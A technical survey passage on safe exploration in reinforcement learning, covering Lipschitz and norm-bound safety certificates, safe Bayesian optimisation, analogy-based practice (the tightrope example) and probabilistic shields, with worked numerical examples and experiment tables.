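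The second extension covers actions with uncertain outcomes. In *Safe Stochastic Explorer*, Shinde, Hirsch and colleagues (2026) assume that the agent knows the probability of each outcome but not the safety function. The agent may take an action only if every possible resulting state passes the Lipschitz test and allows a return to the old safe region. To check for a return, the algorithm looks in each state for an action that has some chance of bringing the agent closer to the old safe region and no chance of taking it out of the new one. It removes every state without such an action and repeats the check, because each removal may leave other states without a way back. As with the strictest guarantees in the first section, the check depends only on which outcomes are possible, not how likely they are.

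In 80 trials on eight simulated maps, the robot reached its intended next state in only 35% of moves and otherwise moved diagonally to one side. The new method reached the goal every time without violating the safety limit. An earlier method that ignored the randomness reached the goal in 35% of trials and violated the limit in the other 65%, although Shinde and colleagues let it check its next intended state and replan.

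They also made a version for continuous motion, which doesn't guarantee a way back and bases safety directly on the Gaussian process. It violated the limit in 6.8% of 425 runs, compared with 49.8% for the earlier method. They attribute its violations and failed runs mainly to poor settings of the Gaussian process. They also say that setting the Lipschitz constant requires prior knowledge of the system, though a cautious overestimate is enough for safety.

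### Data cannot supply the constant

If an agent estimates L during exploration from the steepest change between any two measurements, it gets only a lower bound on L, but guaranteeing safety requires an upper bound.

Suppose the agent measures the safety function at every metre along a one-kilometre path and finds exactly 2 each time, without noise. The steepest change it has seen is zero, so it estimates a Lipschitz constant of zero. But the function could have a 10 cm wide spike down to 0 between two of the measurements. That function would fit all the data and have a Lipschitz constant of 2/0.05 = 40. A 1 cm wide spike would give 400, and narrower spikes would give arbitrarily large constants. Multiplying the estimate by a safety factor doesn't help, because the result is still zero. The agent can't tell the smooth function from the one with the spike, just as it couldn't tell apart the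 two environments at the junction.

An agent can't calculate the Lipschitz constant L before exploring, even if there are finitely many states. Any function on finitely many states has some Lipschitz constant, but that constant depends on the values at unvisited states, which could be anything. The agent could calculate L exactly only after visiting every state, and by then it would no longer need L to decide which states are safe to visit.

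Methods for estimating Lipschitz constants from samples have existed since the 1970s, but the agent would already need the constant to collect those samples safely. Bıyık and colleagues say that their agent could learn its constants online but would then lose its deterministic guarantee.

### Norm bounds in safe Bayesian optimisation

Researchers have argued most directly about these constants in safe Bayesian optimisation, the field from which SafeMDP took its method. Bayesian optimisation searches for the best input to an unknown function when each trial takes a lot of time or money, as when an engineer tunes a robot's controller. In the safe version, every trial must give a result above a threshold. The standard algorithm, SafeOpt, certifies inputs by the same Lipschitz rule as SafeMDP, but it doesn't need a safe path between them because an engineer can try any certified setting next.

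SafeOpt's guarantee also needs the norm bound B. Fiedler, Menn and colleagues (2024), in *On Safety in Safe Bayesian Optimization*, review the mathematical descriptions of this norm and find none that can be used to turn realistic engineering knowledge into a numerical bound. As far as they know, every implementation of SafeOpt and its variants had avoided the problem by replacing the theorem's caution factor with a fixed value, usually 2, 3 or 4, which removes the guarantee.

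They then measured how much that matters by generating 100 random functions with a norm of 10 and running each method 10,000 times on every function, with 20 trials per run. A run counts as unsafe if any trial falls below the threshold. Performance is the share of the possible gain above the threshold that the method achieved.

| Method | Unsafe runs | Unsafe runs on the worst function | Runs that never started | Performance |
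|---|---|---|---|---|
| SafeOpt, caution factor fixed at 2 | 3.95% | 28.62% | 1.93% | 88.8% |
| SafeOpt, norm bound 2.5 (too low) | 0.86% | 13.38% | 3.16% | 88.8% |
| SafeOpt, norm bound 10 (correct) | 0% | 0% | 30.40% | 82.5% |
| SafeOpt, norm bound 20 (too high) | 0% | 0% | 68.34% | 76.7% |
| LoSBO | 0% | 0% | 0.02% | 90.9% |

The runs with a bound of 2.5 were supposed to fail at most 1% of the time. They met that limit on average, but on one function more than 13% of them failed. The guarantee applies to each function separately, so the low average doesn't help an engineer working with that function. Choosing a very large bound doesn't solve the problem either, since doubling the correct value kept more than two thirds of the runs from starting.

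LoSBO is the method that Fiedler and colleagues propose instead. It needs a Lipschitz constant L and a limit E on the size of the measurement error, but no norm bound. After measuring a value *y* at input *x*′, it certifies every input *x* with

*y* − E − L × d(*x*, *x*′) ≥ *h*.

The true value at *x*′ is at least *y* − E. With a reading of 2.1 and an error of at most 0.1, for instance, it is at least 2, as in the first example above. Between *x*′ and *x* the value can drop by at most L × d(*x*, *x*′), so the true value at *x* is at least *y* − E − L × d(*x*, *x*′). If L and E are correct, every trial is safe. The Gaussian process now decides only which certified input to try next, so an engineer can tune it without affecting safety. However, there is no proof that LoSBO will explore the whole safe region.

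Fiedler and colleagues argue that practitioners can interpret L and E, because L limits the rate of change and E limits sensor error. This is an advantage over the norm. But in their experiments, they calculated L from the true function on a fine grid and added 10%. LoSBO therefore achieved its perfect record with a correct L, and the experiments didn't test whether an engineer could find one for an unknown function.

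### Estimating the norm instead

Tokmak, Schön and Baumann (2024) object in *PACSBO* that L and E are usually unknown too, and that estimating a Lipschitz constant is itself delicate. They prefer to keep the norm and estimate it from data. Their algorithm generates random functions that agree with the measurements so far, up to noise, and computes each function's norm from its construction. It then averages these norms and adds a margin for the limited sample size. This gives a valid upper bound if the average norm over infinitely many such functions is at least the norm of the true function, which *PACSBO* has to assume.

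A year later, *Safe exploration in reproducing kernel Hilbert spaces* (Tokmak, Krishnan and colleagues, 2025) replaced the average with a ranking and proved that the whole algorithm is safe with high probability. With the paper's settings, the algorithm generates 1,000 random functions, sorts them by norm, discards at most about 80 of the largest and uses the largest remaining norm. With 99% confidence, this norm is at least as large as the true norm with probability 90%. The Gaussian process's intervals also have a 1% chance of failing, so the safety guarantee is 0.9 × 0.99, or about 89%.

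The method did better than that in tests. On 200 artificial functions, the estimate was too low only twice. On six simulated robots, the method made no unsafe trials. SafeOpt often made unsafe trials when the guess for the norm was small, and mostly explored little or stopped early when the guess was large. The method also tuned the controller of a real pendulum in 30 iterations without an unsafe trial.

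Instead of a guessed bound, the guarantee depends on the assumption that the norms of the true function and the random functions are independent draws from the same probability distribution. Tokmak and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has access to the distribution that true functions come from, and they describe their random functions as an approximation to it that imposes a prior on the true function. The 200 artificial functions were generated by a very similar random procedure, so testing on them was unlikely to expose a bad prior.

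A deep, narrow spike between two measurements has a large norm. If the designer's prior rarely produces random functions with such spikes and the real machine has one, the norm estimate will be too low, and the measurements will not reveal the error. The algorithm uses the measurements to choose which random functions to keep, but the designer's prior determines how those functions behave where there are no measurements. The Mars rover example depended in the same way on a prior belief about unseen terrain.

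Each side correctly identifies the other's weakness. An engineer who knows a physical limit on how fast a quantity can change should prefer LoSBO, because its guarantee is certain and anyone can check its assumption. Without such a limit, the estimated norm at least adapts to the data, but its guarantee is weaker and holds only if the prior is right.

Even physical knowledge can be a poor guide to L in unsafe regions, where the agent needs it most. Tokmak and colleagues expect functions to be roughest there, and give the example of a system that multiplies its distance from a resting point by a constant at every step. After 100,000 steps, a starting distance of 1 shrinks to less than 0.0001 if the constant is 0.9999, but grows to about 22,000 if it is 1.0001. A Lipschitz bound on the final distance as a function of the constant would need an L of more than 100 million. An engineer who had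 tuned the system only well inside the stable range would have seen nothing to suggest that L had to be so large.

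## Known danger labels and a practice tightrope

To cross the trench, the robot from the previous section has to know where its jump will land, so a map marking the trench as unsafe is not enough. Analogous Safe-state Exploration (ASE), an algorithm by Roderick and colleagues, lets an agent learn this by practising the jump somewhere harmless. ASE requires the danger labels, a safe seed and reliable information about which situations behave alike.

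### What labels give the agent

In ASE's setting, the agent knows the reward of every state-action pair in advance, and a negative reward labels the pair unsafe. The agent can therefore avoid every action labelled unsafe without trying it first. If every state offered at least one action without that label, the agent could avoid failure using the labels alone, because it could choose such an action wherever the last one had taken it.

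One state where every action is unsafe is enough to break this guarantee. Suppose an agent on a high platform knows that standing still is safe and that every action in mid-air counts as a failure. It has never tried stepping forward, and that step has no label. In one environment the step leads to a ledge where the agent can stand forever, and in another it leads into mid-air. Both environments have the same labels and fit the agent's observations, so the agent cannot certify the step as safe. The same argument applies to any untried action in any state, because the labels don't show where actions lead.

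### Two ropes

Roderick and colleagues illustrate their solution with Philippe Petit, who walked a tightrope between two towers in 1974. Someone preparing for such a walk would first practise on a similar rope a few feet off the ground.

A state here consists of a rope and a position, such as "practice rope, 3 metres" or "high rope, 3 metres". The analogy map α matches the outcomes of a step on one rope with the outcomes of the same step on the other. It pairs "practice rope, 4 metres" with "high rope, 4 metres", and a fall from one rope with a fall from the other. The agent also receives a number Δ for each two state-action pairs, which limits how much their dynamics differ:

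Σ |P(*s*′ | *s*, *a*) − P(α(*s*′) | *s̃*, *ã*)| ≤ Δ,

where the sum runs over the next states *s*′, and (*s̃*, *ã*) is the matching pair on the other rope. The sum is 0 if the two pairs behave identically and can reach 2 if they have nothing in common. Suppose a step on the practice rope succeeds with probability 0.90 and otherwise leaves the walker in place, while on the high rope it succeeds with probability 0.89. The differences are 0.01 for success and 0.01 for staying in place, so Δ must be at least 0.02.

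The analogy transfers the dynamics but not the labels. Falling off the practice rope is harmless, and the walker can climb back up, but the matching outcome on the high rope is labeled fatal. The walker can therefore learn safely on the practice rope that a certain kind of step sometimes ends in a fall, and rule it out on the high rope.

An analogy can match states that are any distance apart, so an agent can use one to cross a trench. A Lipschitz bound on the dynamics only guarantees that an untried action will land the agent within some radius of where an earlier action did. An analogy with Δ = 0 gives every possible landing state and its probability.

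### What the safety proof needs

ASE's safety depends on only two of its five assumptions and on α and Δ being correct. The other three assumptions ensure that the agent eventually earns nearly as much reward as it safely can.

The agent must start in a safe seed, since without one it can't prove that even its first step is safe. Roderick and colleagues also require the seed to be communicating, so that the agent can move around in it freely and keep learning. A tightrope walker locked out of the practice hall could be perfectly safe in the lobby but couldn't keep practicing.

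Safety also depends on a known minimum transition probability τ, which means that every possible outcome of an action has a probability of at least τ. If τ is 0.1, a step that can end in a fall does so at least 10% of the time, and the chance of seeing no fall in *n* tries is at most 0.9*ⁿ*. For 44 tries this is 0.97%, so 44 tries without a fall show with 99% confidence that the step can't cause one.

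Without τ, no number of tries is enough. A fall with a probability of 1 in 1,000 would go unseen in 44 tries about 96% of the time, and for any longer series, a fall with a small enough probability would be just as likely to go unseen. In *Confidence Sequences for Online Statistical Model Checking of Markov Decision Processes*, Kueffner, Meggendorfer and colleagues (2026) make the same point about verifying systems from samples. Guarantees over an unlimited run are impossible in general unless someone supplies either the list of possible outcomes or a lower bound on their probabilities. A finite MDP always has a smallest nonzero probability, but the agent has to know a positive lower bound on it. Kueffner and colleagues say such bounds are usually known for chemical reactions but are hard to get for error rates that depend on uncertain forces.

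The figure of 44 covers only one named outcome. ASE estimates the whole distribution of outcomes, and after *n* tries in an environment with *N* states it allows for an error of

√( 2 [ln(2*ᴺ* − 2) + ln(1/δ_T)] / *n* ),

where δ_T is the permitted chance that this one estimate is wrong. It considers a state-action pair for certification only if the error is below τ/2. With ten states, τ = 0.1 and δ_T = 1%, that takes about 9,200 tries. The extra tries give some protection against a τ that is too large, because they would reveal any fall more likely than about 1 in 2,000 with 99% confidence. A rarer one could still get through.

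When ASE applies an estimate from the practice rope to the high rope, it adds Δ to the error, and the total must be below τ/2, or 0.05 in this example. An outcome that is impossible on the high rope then has a probability below 0.05 on the practice rope. Since no nonzero probability is below 0.1, the outcome is impossible there too and never appears. An outcome that is possible on the high rope has a probability of at least 0.1 there, so it is also possible on the practice rope, and the walker must have seen it. The outcomes seen in practice are therefore exactly the possible outcomes on the high rope. With Δ = 0.02, the sampling error must be below 0.03, which requires about 25,600 tries.

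ASE repeats this check as data come in, and each repeat adds another chance of error. Kueffner and colleagues show that an agent therefore can't use its full error allowance on every check and stop when the result looks good. They found this mistake in most earlier work on verifying unknown MDPs from samples. ASE avoids it by dividing its allowance among all the estimates it will ever make.

### How the certified set grows

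The agent starts with the seed as its certified set. After new observations, ASE collects all other unlabelled pairs whose outcomes it knows with enough confidence, whether from direct experience or by analogy. It then removes pairs that the agent cannot reach from the certified set, pairs from which the agent has no chance of returning, and pairs that could lead to a state with no acceptable action. ASE repeats these checks until no more pairs are removed, then adds the remaining pairs to the certified set.

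A walker who has learned to step forward on the practice rope, but not to turn round or step back, therefore stays off the high rope. Once the walker has practised all these moves enough, the crossing and the way back can enter the certified set at the same time.

To decide what to practise, ASE plans a route to the goal under the most favourable dynamics that its estimates allow. If the whole route is certified, the agent follows it. Otherwise, ASE searches outwards from the places where the route leaves the certified set, looking for a way back. Whenever it meets a state-action pair it knows too little about, it sends the agent to practise a similar pair inside the certified set. If it finds nothing useful to practise, it rules out the steps that left the certified set and plans a new route. In the tightrope example, the walker needs to practise only the skills relevant to the crossing.

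### What near-optimal reward needs

The best possible policy might be unsafe, so Roderick and colleagues compare ASE with the best policy that stays within the "safe set", which contains every state-action pair from which the agent can return to the seed with certainty and without failing on the way. They assume that this set is communicating, which amounts to assuming that the agent can also reach all of it from the seed.

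Suppose instead that the comparison included a roof beyond the high rope, with the highest reward and a door that locks behind the walker. ASE never makes a move without a way back, so it would always fall short of the best policy. Roderick and colleagues exclude such places from the comparison because an agent looking for them would have to examine every possible way back from every safe region. "Near-optimal" here therefore means close to the best the agent can do while still being able to return.

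The agent must also have at least a 50% chance of reaching any state in a communicating set within H_com steps, where H_com grows no faster than a polynomial in the number of states and actions. It has to travel back and forth between the place it needs to learn about and the place where it can practise.

A corridor with a strong headwind would violate the assumption. Suppose each attempt to move forward succeeds with probability 1/3 and otherwise pushes the agent back one square, unless it is already at the start. Reaching a point 20 squares away takes 6.3 million steps on average, and every extra square roughly doubles the time. The agent is in no danger, but it hardly learns anything. The example Roderick and colleagues give, a walk with equal odds of moving forwards and backwards, isn't slow enough to violate the assumption, because it takes only about 420 steps to cover the same 20 squares.

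The most demanding assumption is that whenever a safe pair lies just outside the certified set, there is a return path from it on which every uncertified pair has a counterpart inside the set with a Δ of at most τ/4. Suppose the only way down from the far platform is a spiral slide, and the practice hall has nothing like it. The slide may be safe, but the walker can't prove it and so never leaves the near side. An agent that crossed anyway might reach what Roderick and colleagues call a false safe island. It could stay there safely, and a safe exit would exist, but it might have no way to practise for the exit on the island.

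### What the theorem covers

The theorem states that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the agent never takes an unsafe action, however long it runs. With the same probability, the agent's expected future reward is more than a chosen ε below that of the best safe policy on only a limited number of steps. This number grows no faster than a polynomial in quantities such as the number of states and actions, 1/τ, 1/ε and H_com.

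The risk doesn't build up over the run, as it would if every step carried the same risk. ASE stops updating its estimate for a pair after a fixed number of tries, so it makes finitely many estimates in total, and the chance that any of them is wrong is at most δ/2. If they are all right, the agent knows every possible outcome of every certified action, and the risk on each later step is zero.

The limit on poor steps is polynomial but can be enormous. The number of tries per pair grows with the fourth power of a planning horizon, so a horizon of 20 steps contributes a factor of 160,000. Roderick and colleagues do not present the bound as tight, and they use experiments to show how much their choice of what to practise saves.

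### Two experiments from 2021

The first experiment uses a grid with a central island of 7 by 7 squares and four smaller islands around it. A line of dangerous squares, one square wide, separates each smaller island from the central one. The agent can move one square or jump two, and 60% of the time it lands one square to the side of its target. Its seed is the central island without the corners, and all the actions that are certain to keep it there. The same action counts as identical (Δ = 0) in two squares that are at most five squares apart in each direction. The agent can therefore practise jumping in the middle of the island before it jumps over the danger.

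The second is a platform game in which the agent jumps between islands. Its jumps are always high from concrete, always low from sand, and equally likely to be high or low from ice. Only a jump from concrete can reach the next island. The first island has all three surfaces and serves as the seed. Two situations count as identical if the agent takes the same action on the same type of surface, or in the air.

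Roderick and colleagues compared ASE with three ordinary methods: R-MAX; ε-greedy, which occasionally moves at random; and MBIE, an optimistic algorithm that ASE builds on. They also made safe versions of R-MAX and ε-greedy by restricting them to the certified set, and made a version of ASE that expands this set in every direction.

| Method | Unsafe states in the grid world (average) | Unsafe states in the platform game (average) |
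|---|---|---|
| MBIE | 85 | 83 |
| R-MAX | 5,016 | 542 |
| ε-greedy | 915 | 768 |
| ASE and the other safe methods | 0 | 0 |

The three ordinary methods had the same analogies as ASE, so it was the restriction to certified actions that prevented the failures. ASE also took far fewer poor steps than the other safe methods before it settled on a good policy.

The experiments didn't test what happens if an analogy is false. Roderick and colleagues built both environments, so they knew which situations behaved identically. They set Δ to 1 for all other pairs, which is too low for pairs with nothing in common, whose true difference can be 2. An error in Δ endangers the agent only if it makes a pair look similar enough to certify. This one doesn't, because a pair with Δ = 1 can never pass the τ/2 test.

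### When the analogy is wrong

Suppose the practice rope is indoors and the high rope is outdoors, where each step carries a 10% chance that a gust throws the walker off. The true difference between the ropes is then 0.2, but the designer forgot about the wind and set Δ to 0. After 9,200 indoor steps without a fall, ASE certifies the same step on the high rope. The walker's chance of surviving a 20-step crossing is about 12%.

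More practice would not help, because the practice rope behaves the same whether or not it is windy outside. The windy and windless environments are another pair that the agent cannot tell apart until it takes the untried action. If Δ is false, the safety proof is still valid, but its conclusion no longer applies to the real rope.

ASE would be slow to correct the mistake even if the first gust only made the walker stumble. For each pair, it uses the estimate with the smallest stated error. After ten steps on the high rope, the estimate from those steps has a stated error of about 1.5, against less than 0.05 for the borrowed estimate, so ASE keeps using the borrowed one despite the stumble. It also never removes a pair from the certified set. A designer could add a rule that cancels an analogy after the first "impossible" outcome, but that outcome might be the fall.

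A net under the first two metres of the high rope would let the walker safely compare that stretch with the practice rope. To apply the result to the rest of the rope, the walker would have to assume, again by analogy, that the wind is no stronger in the middle. The comparison reduces how much the designer has to assume without testing, but some untested assumption is still needed.

### Measuring and learning similarity

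Recent work in robotics tries to measure such differences, usually between a simulator, where practice is easy, and the real machine. Sangeerth, Lavaei and Jagtap (2026), in *Towards Certified Sim-to-Real Transfer via Stochastic Simulation-Gap Functions*, give an example of what can happen when the assumed similarity is wrong. They tested an earlier method that measured the gap between a simple model and a detailed simulator as if the simulator had no randomness. With a controller based on that gap, a wheeled robot hit an obstacle in 44 of 1,000 runs from the same start.

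Their own method allows for randomness. It compares the model with the simulator at densely spaced sample states and uses Lipschitz bounds to cover the states in between. But the resulting bound applies to the average next state, and a 1% chance of sliding a metre moves that average by only a centimetre. The method also has to sample dangerous states, which is harmless in a simulator, but an agent couldn't safely do the same on the real robot. Sangeerth and colleagues therefore assume that the simulator is close to reality, which nobody has checked. Sangeerth and Jagtap (2025) make the same assumption in *Quantification of Sim2Real Gap via Neural Simulation Gap Function*, which presents an earlier version of the method that uses a neural network.

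*SPiDR* (2025) shows that a policy trained in many varied simulators can meet a cost limit on average across them and still exceed it on the real system, by an amount that depends on the policy and on how the simulators differ from the real system. *Constrained Meta Reinforcement Learning with Provable Test-Time Safety* (2026) carries safety over from a family of related tasks to a new one, but leaves changes in the task distribution to future work.

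Other researchers let the agent learn the similarities. *Partially Equivariant Reinforcement Learning in Symmetry-Breaking Environments* (2025) starts from an assumed symmetry and gives each state-action pair a weight that switches to the true dynamics where the symmetry fails. Its values stay close to the true ones if the weights locate the failures correctly, but the walker might have to fall to locate them. *MIRROR* (2026) looks for hidden symmetries in recorded robot data, and notes that whether the data look symmetric also depends on how people collected them. For example, data recorded only in the practice hall would not show the effect of the wind outside.

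Approximate similarity can still speed up learning. In *Safety Representations for Safer Policy Learning* (2025), an agent that reused what it had learned about danger in one task met its safety constraint sooner in another. But if it never updated that knowledge, it eventually performed worse than an agent trained from scratch, because the dangerous states were distributed differently. Such reuse helps an agent that can tolerate some failures, but a proof like ASE's needs a reliable upper limit on the difference.

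The most promising response is to stop relying on the similarity for safety. Tangri and Calliess (2026), in *Probably Safe Sim-to-Real Transfer with Lifetime Validity*, train new policies in a simulator but, before using each one, test it on data that a policy already known to be safe collected in the real environment. If the safe policy takes a long step 10% of the time and the new policy would do so 30% of the time, the test multiplies the costs that follow each recorded long step by three. The weighted data give an upper bound on the new policy's expected cost, and the agent adopts the policy only if this bound is below the limit. A bad simulator then produces policies that fail the test, which wastes data but does not compromise safety.

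Tangri and Calliess also divide a fixed error allowance across an unlimited series of tests. In their experiments, they allowed a 10% chance of ever adopting an unsafe policy, including the initial one. Their method met its guarantee on three benchmarks with deliberately optimistic simulators and earned more reward than the other safe methods.

Their guarantee is weaker than ASE's because it limits only the expected cost. The test also cannot assess an action that the safe policy never takes, since computing the weight would require dividing by zero. The test could help a walker who already crosses the high rope safely to adopt a slightly different step, but there would be no data to test if the walker had never stepped on that rope.

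## A shield built on a known transition graph or a coarse model

The tightrope walker in the last section needed about 9,200 practice steps to establish which outcomes one kind of step can have. A designer who knows the possible outcomes of every action can give the agent the whole transition graph, and the agent can then work out, without practice, which actions can never lead to failure. But a guarantee that allows a small risk also requires the probabilities of those outcomes, and collecting the data to estimate them can be as dangerous as exploring without a shield.

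### What the graph proves

Suppose a warehouse robot can be in five places: a dock, a hall, a ramp, a ledge and a pit. Only the pit is labeled unsafe. The robot can drive forward or back, and its designer knows where each move can lead.

| State | Forward | Back |
|---|---|---|
| Dock | hall | dock |
| Hall | hall or ramp | dock |
| Ramp | ledge | hall or ledge |
| Ledge | pit | ramp or pit |

Constructing the shield starts by marking the pit and works backwards, as it did from the cliff on the icy grid. The first pass marks the ledge, because going forward ends in the pit and going back may end there too. The second marks the ramp, because either move can end on the ledge. The third marks nothing new, because the robot can always go back from the hall to the dock and stay there.

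The robot can therefore avoid the pit with certainty only from the dock and the hall. The shield allows both moves at the dock but only "back" in the hall. These three state-action pairs form a safe seed. SafeMDP and ASE assume they are given a safe seed, but this robot can compute one from the labels and the graph, and only has to start inside it.

### What the graph leaves open

Now suppose there are parcels on the ramp, and the robot's owner accepts a 5% risk of losing the robot on a trip to fetch them. Let *u* be the probability that going back on the ramp ends in a slide to the ledge, and *v* the probability that going back on the ledge ends in the pit. If the robot keeps going back until it either reaches the hall or falls, its risk from the ramp is

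*uv* / (1 − *u*(1 − *v*)).

This is about 0.01% if *u* and *v* are both 1%, and 89% if they are both 90%. The two warehouses have the same graph and labels, so a shield computed from these alone has to treat them alike. It has to block the trip in both warehouses to keep the risk below 5% in each.

The robot can't learn *u* and *v* while it obeys this shield. Every move the shield allows is safe whatever the probabilities are, so the probabilities that matter for safety all belong to moves it blocks. The robot could drive between the dock and the hall for years without learning anything about the ramp, unless it had an analogy that let it apply data from those trips to the ramp.

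### The price of the missing probabilities

Hoeffding's inequality shows how many trials are enough to estimate one risk. If the true risk is *p* and the robot fails in a share *p̂* of *n* independent trials, then

Pr( |*p̂* − *p*| ≥ ε ) ≤ 2 exp(−2*n*ε²).

An estimate within 0.05 of the true value at 99% confidence requires ε = 0.05 and a right-hand side of 0.01, so *n* = ln(200) / (2 × 0.05²), or about 1,060 trials. If the robot is testing "back" on the ledge and the true risk is 10%, about 106 of those trials end in the pit.

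A complete model needs many such estimates, and all must be right at once. *Robust Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Galesloot, Rhemrev and Jansen, 2026) divides the permitted chance of error equally among all the transitions. With 1,000 transitions and 99% confidence overall, each estimate then needs about 2,440 trials.

Hoeffding's inequality holds for every value of *p*, so it requires more trials than necessary when the risk is small. The Clopper-Pearson interval is tighter and needs about a third as many trials in the ledge example, with around 35 failures. But to estimate a 1% risk to within half a percentage point, the robot would still need nearly 4,000 trials and would fail almost 40 times.

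### Estimating the probabilities behind a shield

Brorholt and colleagues try to protect the agent while it collects this data. Their agent starts with the graph and counts how often each move leads to each next state. The algorithm turns these counts into an interval for each probability and computes a new shield from the intervals every 1,000 episodes. The shield allows a move if the agent can then stay safe for 100 steps with at least 95% probability. If no move meets that standard, the shield allows every move whose probability of staying safe is within one percentage point of the safest move's.

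A shield can use either end of a probability interval. If a move has a 10% to 30% probability of leading to an unsafe state and the limit is 20%, a pessimistic shield uses the 30% and blocks the move, while an optimistic one uses the 10% and allows it.

A pessimistic shield can prevent the agent from collecting the data that would show a move is safe. Suppose the limit is 5% and a move has a true risk of 2%. After 50 tries and one failure, the 99% interval from Hoeffding's inequality runs from 0 to 25%, so the shield blocks the move even though its true risk is below the limit. Getting the upper end down to 5% would take about 2,940 tries, but the agent can no longer try the move. An optimistic shield, by contrast, would typically allow a move with a true risk of 20% for about 118 tries, and the agent would fail in about 24 of them.

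Brorholt and colleagues ran into the first problem in their experiments. To solve it, they let the agent ignore the shield on 5% of its steps and choose at random from all possible moves. When they limited the random moves to those the shield allowed, the agent generally stopped trying new actions once it had one acceptable route, and in two of five environments it missed better routes.

The agent therefore has no guarantee during training. On a route of 100 steps, it makes five random moves on average, and any of them could be fatal. The shield also gives little protection at the start. With no data, every move in many states looks unsafe. If they all look equally unsafe, the shield blocks none of them, because each is within one point of the safest. The method assumes that the agent can start a new episode after a failure, which a robot that has fallen into a pit may not be able to do.

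The final policies were much safer than those of an unshielded agent, at least in environments where taking risks brought more reward. In the "crossroads" environment, the agent chooses between a safe road and a more rewarding one on which it may slip into an unsafe state. In "gravity", it collects rewards near a gravity well that can pull it in. Without a shield, the final policy was unsafe in 40.1% of crossroads episodes and 99.2% of gravity episodes, even though the agent was penalized for each failure. With a pessimistic adaptive shield at the standard settings, these rates fell to 0% and 3.9%. In gravity, a shield computed from the true probabilities had a similar rate of 4.5%, but the agent collected a reward of 19.86 instead of 8.27, so not knowing the probabilities reduced the reward by more than half.

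In a third environment, where an aircraft has to avoid a collision, the final policy was unsafe in 8.3% of episodes despite the 5% threshold. Risk over a whole episode can exceed the threshold because the shield doesn't count risks the agent has already taken and relaxes its standard when no move meets it. In the aircraft test, it relaxed the standard most of the time. Brorholt and colleagues also found that pessimism could make the agent less safe. The agent found an imperfect route early and collected data on it, which made the route look safer than less explored ones. Later shields kept the agent on that route even if a safer one existed.

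The results also depend on how many steps ahead the shield looks:

| Steps ahead | Crossroads: unsafe episodes | Gravity: unsafe episodes | Gravity: reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 40.1% | 47.1% | 24.61 |
| 25 | 40.1% | 21.5% | 22.16 |
| 75 | 40.1% | 6.9% | 13.55 |
| 100 | 0.0% | 4.0% | 8.27 |
| 200 | 0.0% | 1.5% | 1.24 |

At crossroads, a shield that looked 75 steps ahead gave no more protection than no shield. A designer who doesn't know how long danger can take to appear can choose a safe lookahead only by making it very large, which gives up reward.

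### Samples gathered beforehand

Hamel-De le Court and colleagues collect all the data before the agent starts to learn. They sample every state-action pair, compute an interval for each transition probability and build the shield from the worst case. If the intervals contain the true probabilities, their theorem limits the risk for the whole run, both for the policies the agent uses during training and for the final one.

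Their shield enforces the limit by keeping a budget of remaining risk. Take the two slippery squares from the first section, each with a 6% chance of a fall, and a limit of 10% for the run. The budget starts at 0.10. If the agent crosses the first square, the budget *y* that remains when it survives has to satisfy

0.06 × 1 + 0.94 × *y* ≤ 0.10,

so *y* is at most 0.043. This is less than the 0.06 that the second crossing requires, and the shield does not let the agent make that crossing for certain. The agent may still cross with a probability of about 71%, which brings the total risk to 10%. If the data showed only that the first square's risk was between 4% and 8%, the shield would use 8%, and the remaining budget would be just 0.022.

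Hamel-De le Court and colleagues tested this on a video-streaming problem, a grid with bombs and a version of Pac-Man, using between 10 and 20,000 samples for each state-action pair and an overall confidence of 95%. Their shields stayed within the risk limit wherever they could build one. With few samples in a slippery version of Pac-Man, the intervals were so wide that no shield could meet the limit. They could always build a shield that treated the observed frequencies as exact, but it often broke the limit at small and moderate sample sizes. They measured safety on only 15 episodes for each of three random seeds, too few to check a small risk limit closely, so the theorem is better evidence for the method than the tests.

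The theorem does not guarantee safety while the samples are being collected. In these experiments they came from a simulator, where a fall does no damage and the experimenter can place the agent in any state. On a real machine, sampling every state-action pair would include the fatal ones. In the cliff grid from the first section, eleven moves lead over the edge: ten downward moves from the row above and the move to the right from the starting corner. An agent that didn't know the graph and tried every move 1,000 times would fall 11,000 times before it had a shield. Sampling in a simulator avoids those falls, but then the proof applies to the real machine only if the simulator's probabilities are right.

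A shield can also be built from records of past behaviour. Galesloot and colleagues built theirs from a fixed dataset, and it helped most when data were scarce. In their Pac-Man test, even the worst 1% of shielded runs did better than the average unshielded run. But an unshielded policy had collected the data. In three of the four tests, that policy mixed a purpose-built policy with random moves in equal parts. In the fourth, which simulates a boat above a waterfall, 95% of the mixture was random moves. The shield's guarantee does not cover any trips over the waterfall during data collection.

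A new agent can learn from data on old accidents without having to repeat them, and using the data is reasonable if the conditions haven't changed. But the data cover only the actions that earlier operators took. For an action nobody has tried, the interval still runs from almost 0 to 1.

### A coarse model of what matters for safety

Sometimes the unknown probabilities don't affect safety, so the agent can learn them without danger. *AlwaysSafe* (Simão, Jansen and Spaan, 2021) gives the example of a robot arm that can overheat. Its designer can track how often the motor has run in the last hour and ignore where the arm is reaching.

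A coarse model of this kind groups many detailed states into one. Two states may share a group only if each action has the same cost in both and leads to each group with the same probability. The designer must supply those costs and probabilities exactly, so a graph is not enough. In return, the agent can start without knowing the rewards or any of the dynamics inside the groups. The guarantee limits the expected cost, which may not show how often an agent fails, as the first section explained.

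In the running example, the agent enters one of two rooms, the first with probability *p* and the second with probability 1 − *p*. In either room, action *a* has a cost of 1 and action *b* has a cost of 0. In the first room only *a* earns a reward of 1, and in the second only *b* does. The expected cost must not exceed 0.1. The agent doesn't know that the true *p* is 0.9. The coarse model merges the two rooms because they have the same costs.

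A policy that uses only the coarse model can't distinguish the rooms. It can choose *a* with probability 0.1 in both, which gives an expected cost of 0.1 whatever *p* is. Its expected reward is 0.9 × 0.1 + 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.18. An agent that knew *p* could raise the expected reward to 0.2 by always choosing *b* in the second room and choosing *a* in the first with probability 0.1/0.9, or about 11%.

Suppose the agent has learned only that *p* lies between 0.8 and 1. If it plans optimistically with 0.8, it chooses *a* in the first room with probability 0.1/0.8 = 12.5%, and its true expected cost is 0.9 × 0.125 = 0.1125, which exceeds the limit. AlwaysSafe therefore checks a detailed policy against every value of *p* in the range before the agent uses it. If the policy fails, the best version of the algorithm keeps lowering the cost limit and planning again until a policy passes. Here it would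 choose *a* in the first room with probability 10%, which is safe even if *p* is 1 and already earns 0.19. If no detailed policy passes, the agent follows the coarse one and keeps collecting data.

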